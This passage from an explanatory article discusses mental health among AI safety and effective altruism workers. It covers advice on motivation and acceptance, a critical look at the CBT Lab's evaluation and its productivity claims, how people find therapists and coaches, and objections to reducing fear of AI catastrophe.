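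Many people scroll through social media because they need a rest, and get up more tense than before. Greenberg suggests replacing scrolling with "glad you did it" activities, such as a walk or a call with a friend, which meet the same need but leave people pleased with how they spent the time. He warns against choosing something productive instead, since work doesn't satisfy a need for rest. Alterman's useful dancing failed for much the same reason. Survey respondents also advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field. Greenberg, who lives in New York, has been shocked on visits to the San Francisco Bay Area by how hard it is to talk about anything but AI.

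In studies of recovery from work, the psychologist Sabine Sonnentag and others have found that people who stop thinking about their jobs in the evening tend to be less exhausted and sleep better. Much of this research is correlational, and exhausting jobs are also harder to stop thinking about, so the findings probably overstate how much a person can gain by changing only their evenings.

### Motivation, acceptance and the futures that matter

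Greenberg borrows a distinction between "dirty" and "clean" fuel from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. People who run on dirty fuel get things done by attacking themselves. Clean fuel is any motive without that psychological harm, such as curiosity, enthusiasm or the company of a collaborator. Greenberg doesn't expect anyone to switch immediately, because people are afraid to give up the method that has always worked for them. He suggests trying other motives on small tasks first.

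Rodriguez said she might study a subject mainly because people would judge her for not knowing it. Greenberg advised her to look for other reasons. If the subject also interested her, she could choose a project that used that interest, even if it was not the quickest way to learn. If she found no other reason, she would at least know that she was studying it only to avoid being judged.

In an experiment by Juliana Breines and Serena Chen (2012), students who had done badly on a hard test studied longer for the next one if researchers first encouraged them to be kind to themselves about it. This is evidence against the fear that people work less without self-criticism, but the experiment measured minutes of study, and the result may not hold over years of work. A high achiever who has always relied on guilt may also do less for a while after giving it up.

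Greenberg's advice on the fear of extinction is to accept that it could happen and keep trying to prevent it. He imagines a patient who will probably die within a year but can improve her odds with treatment. If she denies the danger, she may neglect the treatment, and the thought will keep coming back. Accepting it lets her stop fighting the thought and concentrate on the treatment. Acceptance here means adjusting one's expectations to the facts. Expectations affect how people feel about the same situation. Someone with $7,000 in the bank is miserable if they have just lost $3,000 and delighted if they have just gained it.

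Action may help directly. Some survey respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey gave them no way to say the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg connects this with behavioural activation, a treatment in which depressed people schedule things they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy them and then compare the prediction with the result. In a trial of 440 depressed adults, David Richards and colleagues (2016) found that behavioural activation delivered by junior mental health workers did no worse than CBT delivered by trained psychotherapists. This evidence equally supports other activities, such as dancing the tango, so it isn't a reason to choose AI work in particular as a treatment for despair.

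Rodriguez finds it helpful to think about the futures in which her work can matter. Suppose she sees a 30% chance that humanity is doomed regardless of what she does, a 50% chance that it will be fine regardless, and a 20% chance that the outcome depends on efforts like hers. When choosing between two research projects, she can ignore the first 80%, because neither project would change the outcome in those futures. She lets herself feel sad about the hopeless futures and works for the ones she might affect. Greenberg adds that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident.

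Rodriguez assumes only that something might work, which is more careful than the habit Yudkowsky criticised of assuming that one's own scheme will. But the method is for choosing what to work on. When she decides how much money to save, she also has to count the 50% of futures that turn out fine without her help, because she will need a pension in those.

### Peer groups and the claim of extra hours

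The charity Rethink Wellbeing runs the CBT Lab, an online course for people "committed to doing a lot of good". Participants meet four to six peers and a trained volunteer for weekly 90-minute sessions, and practise CBT techniques in between. A clinical psychologist oversees the course, which takes four to five hours a week for 12 weeks. It is free apart from a deposit of up to $200, which participants get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys.

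*Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 218 participants from 2023 to 2025. Average scores on a 0-to-24 depression questionnaire fell by about two to two and a half points in each year, for example from 9.9 to 7.3 in 2024. Anxiety scores also fell, but the drop was statistically significant only in 2025. Participants also rated themselves as more productive.

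The evaluation had no untreated group, and its evidence is described as preliminary. People tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, so many would have felt better three months later anyway. The evaluation also compared the standard course with a less guided version. People attended only about half of the sessions in the less guided version, against 81% in the standard one, yet the results did not differ reliably. The less guided course may work just as well, or much of the improvement might have happened without any course. With 43 people in one group and 57 in the other, the comparison could also have missed a real difference.

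In 2023, Rethink Wellbeing planned a randomised trial for 2024. It then registered the *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, in which participants chose between versions of the course. The charity acknowledges that this design can't show what the course causes.

Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead told EA Forum readers in August 2026 that the programme could add 4 to 8 productive hours a week. The charity's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024) explains the upper figure. After the course, participants worked an average of 2.7 hours a week longer. They also rated their productivity during working hours about 19% higher, which the charity counted as another 5.2 hours, implying a working week of about 27 hours.

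About a third of the gain therefore comes from longer hours, the factor that Greenberg warns people not to rely on. Longer hours would be good news for a student who had been too depressed to work, but they might be a bad sign for someone who joined because they could never switch off. The rest of the gain depends on people's impressions of their own work, and nobody measured what they produced.

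The average also covers only the 48 of 59 participants who finished and answered the last survey. If the other 11 gained nothing, the average falls from 7.9 hours to 6.4. If half of that gain would have come with time anyway, the course itself added 3.2 hours. That would still make up for the 48 to 60 hours the course takes within about five months if the benefit lasted, but the data stop at week 12.

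One forum member worried that advertising therapy as a way to get more done would put more pressure on people who were already under too much. Sam Bernecker, the programme manager, replied that some effective altruists don't feel they deserve help for their own sake, but will come if they are promised it will make them more productive. The sessions then address the belief that a person has to be productive to be worth anything. This may work, but a participant who feels happier without getting more done could still think they have failed.

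### Therapists, coaches and friends

80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* recommends the Mental Health Navigator, a service that helps effective altruists find support. A coach wrote in August 2026 that the service listed 80 providers. Outside conferences, the coach had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from the community in nearly five years of coaching, and had taken on fewer than half of those people. The coach concluded that there were enough professionals but the people who needed them weren't getting in touch.

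Another coach disagrees about the cause, reporting in *Knowing too much alone* that people in AI safety struggle to find anyone who understands the subject. When they try to talk about how they feel, they end up explaining alignment and timelines for 20 minutes, or the listener assures them that somebody must have it under control. With a therapist, the explanation can take up most of a session. The coach admits to having a professional interest and to generalising from people who had already decided to talk.

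Demand for one coach was low, but people may still want help. More than 350 people applied to Rethink Wellbeing's programme in 2023, and 42 took part. Price may explain some of the difference in demand, since private coaching and therapy are expensive. The person who started the August discussion had looked for a therapist and hadn't found the existing directories very helpful.

Greenberg thinks a listener needs less background than people suppose. He advises against trying to convince friends and relatives about AI, and suggests telling them instead that the work is disturbing to think about. Most people can sympathise with that whatever they believe. Rodriguez doubted that all of her family could. Even so, survey respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to name these as the most helpful of the remedies they had tried.

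Peers in the same field don't need things explained to them, but they may also be colleagues, housemates or future employers. Leverage's staff got into trouble partly because the same people filled all these roles. The CBT Lab reduces this risk with a fixed end date, outside supervision and participants from more than 35 countries.

### Objections to turning the fear down

Fear sometimes gets people to act when nothing else would. A LessWrong writer who wanted more psychological support for AI safety staff also complained that some of them act as if nothing unusual were happening and don't push themselves hard enough. Greenberg's advice about expectations could make this worse, because a person who adjusts to every piece of bad news may come to see anything as normal.

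Few people would choose to feel no fear at all. But constant fear is a poor warning system, since someone who is just as frightened before and after a new model's release learns nothing from the feeling. Thresholds written down in advance are more reliable, such as a date on which someone who has stopped saving money will start again. One of the LessWrong writer's readers pointed out that the best psychological response also depends on the strategic situation, including timelines, and that a response that helps in some situations does harm in others.

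If distress and dedication both come from the stakes, it may also be hard to remove the distress without losing the dedication. Greenberg's methods at least don't try to change the belief about the stakes. In the 2024 CBT Lab, one in five participants said the course had made them more committed to effective altruism, and none said it had made them less committed. But the people who left early may have felt differently, and commitment to a movement is not the same as effort, since a successful course might mean working less for some participants.

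All of this advice asks the individual to change. The forum post *EA is bad for mental health* argues that some of the strain comes from the movement's philosophy and will remain unless the philosophy changes. Employers also cause strain. Maria Panagioti and colleagues (2017) pooled controlled studies of burnout among doctors and found that changes to the organisation, such as shorter shifts or lighter workloads, reduced burnout more than training for the doctors, though neither had a large effect.

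Greenberg's advice is still useful where there is no employer to reform. Many people in AI safety live on grants or short fellowships, and some of the pressure comes from their own wish for admiration. Individual and organisational changes can also be combined. One participant in the August discussion suggested that new employees write a plan for their working hours and time off before they start, and share it with their manager. Another had worked in a different safety-critical industry, where people responsible for similar problems at competing firms met regularly to solve them. The meetings had eased the feeling of carrying a problem alone, though they were not meant as emotional support. Other changes, such as extending a four-month grant to two years, are up to funders.
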